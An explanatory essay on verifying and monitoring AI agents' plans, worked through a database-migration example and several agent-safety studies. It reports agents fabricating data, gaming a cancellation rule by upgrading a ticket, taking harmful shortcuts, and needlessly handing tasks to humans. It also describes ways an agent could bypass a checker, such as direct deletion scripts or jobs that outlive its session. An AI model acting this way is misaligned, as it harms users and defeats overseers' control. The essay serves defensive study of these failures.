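When the administrator read *b, c, v, d*, they could see what each step was for as well as the order. Planning researchers use the term "causal link" for this kind of connection, in which one action produces a condition that a later action or the goal needs. The approved plan contains several:

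- The backup provides a way to recover if the deletion turns out to be a mistake.
- The copy puts the records in the new database, where the verification tool looks for them and the goal requires them.
- The verification provides evidence that the deletion is safe.
- The deletion removes the old database, as the goal requires.

The deletion rule protects the links that lead into the deletion. It doesn't mention the copy or the goal, so a repair can cut the link between them and still pass the check. The administrator probably didn't think to require the agent to copy the records, because the plan they were reading already included that step.

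### Why blocking can't make an agent finish

A monitor can't enforce the goal the way it enforces the deletion rule, because finishing the task is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, which no finite trace can violate. A monitor that blocks an action only when a violation has become certain would therefore never act to enforce the goal. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if its only response is to stop the program, since stopping an agent can prevent a bad action but can't carry out a missing copy.

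Alpern and Schneider also divide a program's correctness into two parts. Partial correctness means the program never finishes with a wrong result, which is a safety property. Termination means it does finish, which is a liveness property. The migration's goal condition divides the same way. Software can prevent the migration from being marked complete until the new database holds every record, but that doesn't ensure the records get copied. The theorem about closing a task in Zhu and Wang's system has the same limit, since it applies only if the agent reaches the end.

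More powerful monitors can enforce some properties beyond safety. One kind holds actions back until it has verified that the whole sequence is acceptable, but a migration agent needs the real result of a copy to choose its next action. Another kind inserts its own actions. This would work for a simple duty such as notifying the support team, which the surrounding software could do itself after the deletion. But inserting another copy command won't help if the copy keeps timing out.

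Adding a deadline to a duty to do something eventually lets a monitor detect when the duty has been missed, but not necessarily prevent the miss. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passing of time, so it cannot delay a 22:00 deadline.

The monitor can still give a useful warning by working backwards from the deadline. If a copy can take up to 3.5 hours and the verification takes one, the agent has to start copying by 17:30 to be sure of finishing by 22:00. If no copy is running at 17:30, the monitor can alert the administrator, who then has four and a half hours to extend the deadline or find another solution.

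A plan is easier to assess when the checker has all of it in advance, because it can follow each branch to its last step and check whether the notice or the copy is there. The agent may still fail to carry out the plan, or the plan's actions may not work, but the checker can reject a plan that would miss the goal even if everything went well.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how runtime blocking affects the completion of tasks. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They tested three designs:

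- **Tool-Calling:** the model calls tools directly and nothing checks the calls.
- **Triad:** the same model acts in turn as planner, actor and verifier, and the verifier applies general good sense.
- **Triad-Safety:** the verifier also receives explicit safety rules.

Three runs of every task brought the total to 2,970 conversations. When the verifier rejected a call, the actor could revise it, but after three rejections in one turn the system accepted the last proposal anyway.

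A task counted as a success if the final database matched the correct one, and as a safe success if the agent also broke no rule along the way. The table compares the design without a verifier with Triad-Safety.

| Model | Tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
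| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, with the highest figure for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Yet the safe success rate (SSR) stayed below 5% in every setting but one, where plain Triad reached 5.3%. Dantas and colleagues summarise the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but neither verifier lowered the rate for either model in either domain. The rate was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and both verifiers raised it by at least four percentage points on GLM-4-9B's airline tasks.

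The agents' main problem was making up data. In the retail tasks, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's conversations included an invented or otherwise ungrounded value, typically a user or order number. The verifier had instructions to approve every tool that searches for information, so a search with an invented name would pass. This probably explains how the agents broke the rules so often even though the verifier caught nearly all the violations it checked for.

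Agents recovered poorly after a block, but they also did poorly on the tasks in general. With Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B completed 20.9% of the airline tasks and 17.4% of the retail tasks in which the verifier had intervened, while GLM-4-9B completed 23.9% and 6.1%. Sah and colleagues also report a recovery rate near zero for retail, but it covers a narrower group of safety rejections, of which GPT-OSS-20B had only three. Across both verifier designs, agents completed 18.7% of the tasks with a rejection and no other error, and 21.3% of those with neither a rejection nor an error. They completed only 7.7% of the tasks with both a rejection and a tool error, which matters for plan repair because it usually starts with a tool error.

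More attempts wouldn't have helped much. In 28 conversations, the actor used up all three attempts in a single turn, and the verifier gave the same reason each time. Only one of these conversations succeeded. Dantas and colleagues suggest that models may handle refusals badly because their training includes few of them, but they present this as an untested hypothesis.

The "tax" in the title refers to the extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the design without one, partly because they also added a planning step. Dantas and colleagues rate the finding about safe success as very low certainty because it comes from a single unreplicated study. The study is better evidence that catching bad actions doesn't produce good outcomes than that it prevents good outcomes.

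### Proving a plan before running it

If a check only rejects what an agent proposes, the agent has to work out for itself how to get back to its goal. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a verified plan to return to. A language model writes the plan in a restricted programming language, and a program tries to prove that the plan is sound before the agent calls any tool.

The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph of states joined by transitions. A transition can call a tool, and a condition called a guard determines whether the agent may take the transition. For example, in a plan for cancelling a flight reservation, the agent looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. Otherwise, the agent stops. The plan's final states are either "accepting", meaning the agent has completed the task, or "halting", meaning it can't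 safely continue.

The proofs use Σ(*s*), a formula describing everything known about the plan's variables when the agent reaches state *s*. An automated verifier called Dafny then tries to establish the following:

- **Tool contracts:** whenever the plan calls a tool, the tool's precondition P holds. If *g* is the guard on that call, then Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* → P.
- **Progress:** the agent always has a way forward. If the guards leading out of *s* are *g*₁, ..., *g*ₙ, then Σ(*s*) → (*g*₁ ∨ ... ∨ *g*ₙ). Dafny also checks that no state in the plan is unreachable.
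- **Policy:** every path through the plan satisfies every rule by the time it reaches a final state.

The cancellation plan fails the policy proof because the airline also requires the agent to check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. The verifier reports the broken rule and the model revises the plan, with up to eight retries. If no version passes, the agent continues with the best one, and a runtime monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. When a call is blocked, the agent sees the remaining steps of its plan and can continue from there.

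The policy proof covers duties that a blocking monitor can't enforce. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria confirms in advance that every successful path includes this step, and checks again for unmet duties when the task ends.

In the progress proof, a halting state counts as an end, so a plan can pass and still turn the customer away. Only an experiment can show whether the agent completes more tasks.

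He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline, 114 retail, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs. They chose Toolathlon tasks that involve files, documents and command lines. The table shows results for the strongest model and one of the weaker ones.

| Model | Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed within the rules, no guard | Completed within the rules, Soteria |
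|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

With Soteria, no agent broke a rule in any task. The share of tasks completed within the rules was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark. The alternatives were using no guard and using one of three existing guardrail systems.

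The perfect conformance shows that the monitor enforces its 98 rules, but leaves open whether those rules fully capture the written policies. He and colleagues wrote the rules themselves with help from a language model, and corrected some and added others while auditing the results. They then measured conformance against these same rules.

The gains in task completion are stronger evidence for the approach. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria completed at least as many tasks as the best alternative with every model, even ignoring the alternative's violations. A plan seems to help overly cautious agents as well as reckless ones. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 handed 23 retail tasks to a human, sometimes after collecting everything it needed to finish. The plan specified which change it should make.

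On Toolathlon, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guard, five of them within the rules. With Soteria, it completed eight, all within the rules. An approver would probably prefer the result with Soteria, even though the agent completed fewer tasks.

He and colleagues also added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. GPT-5.4 mini completed 44% of tasks within the rules with an unverified plan, 46% with verification, 50% when the planner could also use ready-made plans for standard procedures, and 60% with the monitor. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding shares were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. Most of the improvement came from the monitor, and formal verification of the plan contributed little. Gemini's overall completion rate stayed at 62% when the monitor was added, so blocking turned rule-breaking successes into compliant ones. These agents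 had a plan to fall back on, which may explain why they coped with blocks better than Sah and colleagues' agents did. The two studies also used different models and rules, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

Most of these figures come from one attempt at each task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4 mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the rule-based system AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost an average of $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

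### Putting the goal into the approval

The most direct remedy is to include the goal condition in what the administrator approves. The checker can then reject a repair that doesn't lead to the goal, even if the repair breaks no other rule.

To do this, the checker needs an action model, which states what each action requires and what it changes. Plan validation means stepping through the plan with this model and testing the goal condition at the end. For *b, v, d*, it goes as follows:

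| After | Backup exists | New database holds every record | Old database exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | Yes |
| *b* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *v* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *d* | Yes | No | No |

Every step is possible and the plan satisfies the loose deletion rule, but it fails because the new database is still empty at the end. The middle column also shows the agent which missing causal link to fix, since no action in the plan changes "No" to "Yes".

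Plans with branches need a more careful test. In the repair that verifies the second copy, the agent deletes the old database only if the two match and otherwise stops, so one branch never reaches the goal. A checker that required every branch to succeed would reject this repair but accept a plan that deletes the original whether or not the copy matches. The test should require the plan to reach the goal when its actions work as expected, and let other branches stop only for reasons the approval allows, such as a failed verification. Without that limit, an agent could add a branch that stops at any minor difficulty.

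The software also has to carry outstanding duties, such as the notice to the support team, from one repair to the next, as Zhu and Wang's check does. If each duty has a deadline, the software can alert someone when a notice is overdue without waiting for the agent to declare that it has finished.

### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

A plan can satisfy its goal condition without achieving what the person wants, because the condition tests only a proxy for that goal. Suppose the migration's goal condition compares the new database with the backup. If the backup missed a tenth of the records, an agent that copies only the other nine-tenths will satisfy the condition. Comparing the new database with a list of records made before the agent started would reveal the missing records, but someone has to notice the problem before adding this check.

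Sah and colleagues give an example from one of their retail tasks. A simulated customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted this. The agent never established who the customer was, but it still earned full marks because the benchmark compares only the final database with the correct one.

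In one airline task from He and colleagues, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. An agent running without a monitor upgraded one of them to business class, which the policy lets customers cancel, then cancelled both and received full marks. He and colleagues call the upgrade an unintended workaround and say their monitor would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had checked for flown flights. But the cancellation rule printed in their paper accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed as business class. An agent could apparently satisfy it by upgrading the ticket, looking it up again and checking for flown flights.

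*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) measures this kind of failure with 45 desktop tasks. The tasks keep the instructions and success tests of existing tasks but change the surroundings so that a convenient shortcut would do damage. In one, the agent is asked to clear the user's YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. Deleting all of it passes the original test, so an added test checks that the other entries are still there.

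Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the stated goal in all 45 tasks, but in 17 of them it broke one of the added conditions. When a second language model reviewed each action in advance, harmful completions fell only to 15, two tasks ended unfinished, and safe completions stayed at 28. The added tests identified the harm reliably because they checked specific files, settings and permissions. Harm is harder to detect for a reviewer that sees one action at a time, because the user did ask for history to be deleted.

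Even an accurate goal condition leaves out much of what makes a result good. All the customer records could arrive in the new database while searches become ten times slower, or the copying could slow down the company's website on its busiest evening. The administrator may also care about the order of the steps. Both *b, c, v, d* and *c, v, b, d* satisfy the deletion rule and the goal, but the second backs up the old database only after copying from it. If a faulty copying tool damaged the old database, the backup would contain the damage. The original plan put the backup first, and the administrator may have approved the plan without thinking of that order as a separate requirement.

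## What the check assumes about tools, state and the world

A checker works from a model of the actions and the current state, not from the databases themselves. When it allows a repaired plan, it has shown only that the plan stays within the approval if the model is right. The plan *b, c, v, d* could follow the strict deletion rule and still leave the company without a usable backup if the backup tool saved an empty file.

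Zhu and Wang's safety theorem has eight premises, and they note that the proof doesn't show that any real installation meets them. Some premises concern the system's own logic, for example, that the checker applies its rules correctly and that the task starts from a safe position. Another requires a single authority behind the whole task, so the theorem doesn't cover a migration that two administrators authorize under separate contracts. The premises that connect the model to the world are harder to establish, because no calculation inside the model can test them.

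### Actions that bypass the checker

Complete mediation means every consequential action passes through the checker. Zhu and Wang's guarantee covers only actions that go through their "commit adapter", the component that carries out approved actions.

Suppose the migration agent also has a command line and the database password. If the official deletion tool times out, the agent might run a script that deletes the old database directly. This is an ordinary workaround for a broken tool, but the checker would have no record of a deletion. The agent could also schedule a job that runs after its session ends, or the deletion could pass the checker under another name, such as "clean up".

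The best protection is to close the other routes, for example by storing the password where only the adapter can use it. Zhu and Wang say their system doesn't replace this kind of credential isolation, and that anyone who deploys it has to analyse every path by which the agent could cause an effect. This premise is fairly easy to test, since an engineer can try to delete a test database without going through the adapter.

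### The action checked and the action executed

Zhu and Wang's final check before execution compares actions byte for byte, but identical text can refer to different things at different times.

Suppose the company uses the name "customers-inactive" for whichever database isn't serving its website. After the website switches to the new database, the name refers to the old one, and the checker approves deleting it. An engineer then finds a fault and switches the website back. The name now refers to the new database, which holds every record that customers added in the meantime. The deletion command still matches the approved text, but it deletes the wrong database. Approving a permanent identifier instead of a name would prevent this.

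### Tools that don't do what their contracts say

Each tool contract in Soteria, by He and colleagues, states a precondition and what the tool guarantees after a call. A payment tool, for example, might guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. Proofs about a plan assume these guarantees hold. A language model drafts the contracts from the tools' descriptions and a person then inspects them. A mistake in a description could therefore end up in the proof if the inspector misses it.

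Soteria compares each tool's result with the tool's contract during execution. If they don't match, it aborts the task, because the proof about the plan is no longer trustworthy. This check would catch a payment tool that returned no confirmation number, but it would miss one that returned a number without making the payment. Aborting can't undo the call that revealed the problem.

### What "verified" means

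Grounding is the link between a symbol in the model and a fact in the world. The letter *v* stands for the event that the verification tool ran, but the data is safe only if every record matches. A lot can go wrong between the two:

| Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The tool ran | It may have found missing records |
| The tool reported a match | It may have compared only a sample, or the wrong databases |
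| The tool compared every record in the right databases and found a match | Another program may have added a record since |

The rule about flown flights from He and colleagues requires evidence like that in the second row, because the check must cover the same reservation and return "true". Likewise, a migration rule that requires a match should name the two databases.

The reliability of a reported match depends on the tool. Suppose that 100 of the million records in the old database are missing from the new one, and the tool looks up 1,000 records at random. The chance that it picks none of the missing records is about 0.9999^1000, or 90%. The tool would then report a match, and the checker would correctly find that the agent had followed the rule.

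Zhu and Wang's checker takes the state from a trusted source, not from the agent's claims. This protects against an agent that makes things up, but a trusted tool can still report the wrong state if it checks too few records.

### Stale state

A fact can also become false after the agent records it but before the agent uses it. Zhu and Wang's expiring verdicts guard against this only if something detects the change and no change can happen between the final check and the action. A company with several programs writing to the old database could block all writes from the start of the verification until the deletion.

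Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and these can be months old. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found 40 likely cases of an agent relying on old information despite evidence that it no longer applied, with consequences such as a failed task or an unsafe change. The count is rough because a language model picked out the candidates.

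In the main example, an agent's stored record lists a branch of a code repository as unprotected, so the agent plans a force push, which would overwrite the branch's history. But the branch is now protected, and force pushes to it are prohibited. A checker that used the same record would allow the push even if the approval prohibited force pushes to protected branches.

StateWise tries to correct such records before the agent acts:

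1. It removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record is "decision-critical".
2. It investigates whether each of these records is still valid. For facts that a program can observe, it looks at the current environment. For a developer's intentions, it asks the developer.
3. It corrects any defective record in storage, and keeps the old value and the evidence for the change.
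4. The agent plans again from the corrected records, and a separate check compares the new action with the records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If an important record remains unresolved, the agent stops.

In the example, StateWise finds that the branch is protected, so the agent instead opens a pull request, which proposes the change without overwriting anything.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner. The agent had to act in 125 cases, and the right response in the other 25 was to stop.

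| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with approval of actions | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong record, with approval and a stated rationale | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Asking for approval prevented the unsafe actions but did almost nothing to help the agent finish its work, since the agent can't learn from a refusal which of its beliefs is wrong. When reminded to refresh its information, the agent did so in 105 of 150 runs, but only 42% of the runs ended correctly and safely. StateWise did better than an unaided agent with the correct record, so some of its advantage must come from more than fixing the planted error, perhaps from its extra checks and questions.

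A blocked action also leaves the wrong record in place for the next task. Across 32 sequences of four tasks, the agent completed every task after the first correctly and safely in 90.6% of sequences with StateWise and in none without help. For this kind of failure, checking the facts behind a plan helped far more than checking the resulting action. Removing the investigation of the records lowered StateWise's score on the 150 cases by 78.7 percentage points, while removing the final check of the action lowered it by only 2.7.

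However, the test cases were favourable to StateWise because each had a single defective record and simulated developers answered the questions. StateWise also needs a reliable source to check against, which is easier to find for a branch setting than for the behaviour of an outside service.

### Effects that nobody modelled

An action model contains only the effects its author thought of. In the migration's model, *d* removes the old database and leaves everything else unchanged. But if the backup is on the same disk and the deletion tool wipes that disk, the backup disappears too. And if the company's invoicing software still reads from the old database, the next invoices will fail. The checker would predict neither effect, so the plan would pass.

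Zhu and Wang point out that withdrawing an approval prevents later actions but can't reverse one that has already happened.

### The dispute over world models

AI safety researchers disagree about how much a guarantee based on a model is worth. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Its framework combines a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, with a safety specification and a verifier. A plan check has the same structure on a smaller scale, with an action model, an approved constraint set and a checker.

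In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong. The talk criticizes, for example, a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, even though biologists don't yet know what much of the human genome's output does.

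Andrew Dickson similarly argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get good enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the correct running of the onboard software but not the physical landing.

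The main reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. What matters is that the model includes everything that could really happen, which is called a sound overapproximation. The argument then has two parts:

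real behaviour ⊆ modelled behaviour ⊆ permitted behaviour

If both inclusions hold, the real behaviour is permitted. In the migration, the model could allow a copy to take 1 to 3.5 hours and the notification service to fail at any time.

A checker can prove the second inclusion, but the first is a claim about the world that needs evidence from outside the model. Making the model broader makes that claim safer but the model less useful. If the model allows any tool to do anything, it certainly includes reality, but no plan will pass. The approach needs models broad enough to be true and narrow enough to permit useful work. A commenter under the reply dismisses this as infeasible. An advocate responding to Dickson agrees with most of the specific objections but expects AI systems to become much more mathematically sophisticated. That could make models easier to build, though somebody would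 still have to compare them with the world.

Dickson also criticises advocates for promising a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the framework doesn't depend on such a promise. This makes the claim more modest, but a proven limit of 1% depends on the model as much as a limit of zero does.

The reply's other defence is to watch for differences between the model's predictions and what happens, and to switch to a more cautious controller when they appear. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can test whether the condition still holds. The sceptical commenter likes runtime monitoring but goes too far in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

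But switching to a cautious controller requires a safe state to return to. The reply describes a design in which the verifier only has to confirm, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still recover. The migration agent can recover from nearly any surprise by stopping, but only until it deletes the old database, which still has all the records. The administrator could extend that period by requiring the agent to take the old database offline for a month before deleting it. The delay would protect against many errors in the model, including ones nobody has thought of.

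People are even harder to model than machines. Another commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and a smaller version of that problem arises whenever a plan affects people. A checker can confirm that a notice goes to the right customers, but not that they'll believe it's genuine. The case for formal guarantees is therefore stronger when the approver controls the tools and can test them, as in much of the migration, than when the outcome depends on how people react.

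### What a reviewer can and can't see

A person reading the repaired plan can use knowledge that isn't in the model, even if nobody wrote a rule about it in advance. The administrator may remember that the backups share a disk with the old database, or that the verification tool reported a false match last month. A reviewer can also ask about a plan that seems strange without knowing exactly what is wrong.

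But reading a plan doesn't reveal the state of the databases. The text looks the same whether the verification tool compared every record or only a thousand, and whether the agent's notes date from this morning or last year. An administrator who approves the deletion at 21:00 can't account for a record that another program adds at 21:05. A fresh review is more useful when the administrator also gets evidence that didn't come through the agent, such as record counts taken directly from each database.

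## Obtaining constraints from instructions, demonstrations and approved plans

Few administrators can write temporal logic, but a program can draft the rules for them from plain-English instructions, records of how a skilled person does the job, or plans the administrator has already approved. None of these fully determines the rules, so the program has to fill in the rest.

### Translating an instruction

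Suppose the administrator types, "Don't delete the old database before verifying the copy." Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, describe a way for a language model to translate such sentences for a robot:

1. Find the phrases that name events, here "delete the old database" and "verifying the copy".
2. Match each phrase to a proposition in a fixed vocabulary, here *d* and *v*.
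3. Translate the rest of the sentence, "Don't do A before B", into a formula with placeholders.
4. Put the propositions back into the formula.

The matching step can fail because the vocabulary lacks what the administrator meant. For example, no formula about *v* can require the verification tool to have found a match. The third step can fail because a word like "before" fits several formulas:

| Formula | What it requires | Problem |
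|---|---|---|
| G(*d* → O *v*) | A verification at some point before each deletion | Permits *b, c, v, c, d*, with its unverified second copy |
| ¬*d* U *v* | No deletion until a verification, which must happen | An agent that stops after a failed copy breaks the rule |
| G(*v* → F *d*) | A deletion after every verification | Requires a deletion even if the tool found missing records |
| G(*d* → (¬*c* S *v*)) | A verification before each deletion, with no copying in between | None of the above |

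All four are well-formed, so a syntax check would accept any of them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) lists other sources of ambiguity in ordinary requirements, such as omitted conditions, specialist terms and references to other documents.

### How accurate the translations are

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents' plans safe. Their main evidence is that language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of task descriptions on one benchmark. The figures come from a revised version of *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The study first appeared in July 2024 and covers models released that year, but newer models do much better.

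Planetarium tests how well a model translates descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input for planning software. Each description gives a starting state and a goal, such as turning several stacks of blocks upside down. A program converts the model's answer and the correct one into graphs, adds facts that the goals imply, and tests whether the graphs match.

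The 24.8% figure is for GPT-4o with no examples in its prompt. Of its answers, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, so ordinary tools would accept most of the wrong answers. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Zuo and colleagues had trained further for this task. Some of the errors were fairly shallow. The models often added object types missing from the supplied vocabulary, probably because versions with types are common online, and accuracy rose a lot when the scoring ignored types.

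In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (September 2026), Rosa, Santos and colleagues tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems. The models could revise an answer up to twice after automatic feedback.

| Model | Correct, no example in the prompt | Correct, one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

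The revisions explain little of the improvement, since the two stronger models were right at least 93% of the time on their first attempt. Problem size may explain more. About 80% of the problems in the full Planetarium dataset contain more than 40 statements, while the problems of this kind in the new study averaged about 18. The old range is still out of date for the best models, but the new figures are not scores on the original test.

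Budgets and deadlines need a version of PDDL with numbers and durations, and the results there were less clear. Claude Opus 4.7's answers passed all the automatic checks in at least 93% of cases but matched the reference version in only 22% to 25%. Some mismatches may be harmless, because two different files can describe the same task, but Rosa and colleagues found real omissions among the errors, such as missing starting values or a missing quantity to minimize.

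These tests mostly concern starting states and goals. Translation into linear temporal logic is a closer match for ordering rules. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,475 formulas, each with four English versions, and accepted any answer logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% to 69% right and GPT-5.5 got 63% to 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and more deeply nested.

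Bayat and colleagues generated the formulas at random, and the largest are far more complicated than anything in the migration. The wording of the English paraphrases was also part of the difficulty. A person inspected each paraphrase that every model had failed on, and 29.3% of the paraphrases were rewritten as a result, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. The rewriting could hardly have lowered the scores, because every model had already failed on the inspected paraphrases.

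Smaller and older models need more help. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated between 7.1% and 15.4% of requirements correctly. A purpose-built system reached 27.8%, although 93.7% of its formulas were well-formed. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 7.1% to 40.0% by restricting its output to valid formulas and showing it relevant examples. Newcomb and Ochoa, however, conclude that current general models are becoming useful assistants for people who write specifications, based on 450 formulas that six models wrote for 15 requirements from real software projects.

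All the rules in an approval also have to be right. If a model translates each rule correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that ten rules are all correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so someone has to check the translated rules.

### Checking the translation

Yang and colleagues had experts in temporal logic check the formulas, reasoning that reading a formula is easier than writing one. Their "safety chip" turned the checked formulas into an automaton, blocked any action that would break a constraint and gave the agent the reason. They tested it in 2023 with GPT-4 on simulated household tasks, with up to five constraints at a time. One set of constraints covered only the order in which the agent entered rooms, and the other also covered objects.

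| How the agent received the constraints | Rooms: safe | Rooms: task done | Objects: safe | Objects: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Formulas checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Some translation errors let the agent break a rule, and others blocked it from finishing. The perfect safety scores show that enforcement worked once the formulas were settled, but they don't measure the experts' accuracy, because a violation meant entering a state that the automaton ruled out. The experts had also written the English constraints themselves, so they knew exactly what each was supposed to mean.

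An administrator who doesn't know temporal logic needs another way to check. Favier, La and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework*, present a system in which the user never sees a formula. It produces constraints in PDDL3, a version of PDDL that can restrict the whole course of a plan as well as its end:

1. A language model breaks the instruction into simpler constraints and explains its choices, and the user can correct them.
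2. The model encodes each constraint in PDDL3, and a program checks the syntax.
3. A different language model translates the encoding back into English for the user to compare with the original. Using another model reduces the risk of repeating the first one's misreading.
4. A planner finds a plan that meets the constraints, and the user watches a simulation of it.

The paper is a short demonstration with no accuracy figures. Favier and colleagues note that the system can't encode a constraint that refers to facts missing from the planning model. This is the same problem as having no proposition for a successful match.

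Translating the formula back into English can also hide an error. A language model might well turn ¬*d* U *v* back into "don't delete before verifying", which is almost exactly what the administrator typed. Bayat and colleagues use fixed grammatical rules instead of a model, so the English follows the formula's structure. But their template for "until" is "φ₁ holds until φ₂ holds", which leaves out that the second event must happen. The administrator could approve the sentence without noticing that the rule requires the agent to verify.

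A concrete case would reveal this faster: "If the agent stops after a failed copy without verifying, it breaks this rule. Is that what you want?" The simulation in Favier and colleagues' system helps in a similar way, but it shows only one of the plans the constraints allow, and the dangerous plans are usually among those it doesn't show.

### Learning from what a demonstrator avoids

People follow some rules that are so familiar they never think to write them down. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer these rules from behaviour. It assumes that the demonstrator's reward is known, then looks for options that would have earned a high reward but that the demonstrator never took. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published an influential method in 2020, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

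Suppose an engineer can copy the records from the live database in one hour, from last night's backup in two hours, or through a contractor's server in three. The known reward is the negative of the time taken. In ten recorded migrations, the engineer used the backup every time. The method assumes that people usually choose high-reward options but sometimes choose others:

P(route | C) = e^(−hours) / Z(C)

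C is the set of bans, and Z(C) is the sum of e^(−hours) over the routes that C permits. A banned route has probability zero. The method then works as follows:

1. List the possible constraints. Here they are bans on single routes.
2. Discard any that the demonstrations break, such as a ban on using the backup.
3. Calculate how probable the demonstrations would be if each remaining ban were in force.
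4. Add the ban that makes them most probable.
5. Repeat until another ban would improve the explanation by less than a set threshold.

| Bans | Chance of using the backup once | Chance of using it ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | About 1 in 1.3 million |
| Contractor's server | 26.9% | About 1 in 500,000 |
| Live database | 73.1% | 4.4% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The program therefore first infers a ban on copying from the live database. This is plausible, since copying could slow down the company's website. The threshold determines whether the program also bans the contractor's server, which the engineer may have avoided only because it is slow. A ban that the demonstrations obey can never make them less probable, so without a threshold the program would forbid everything the engineer didn't do.

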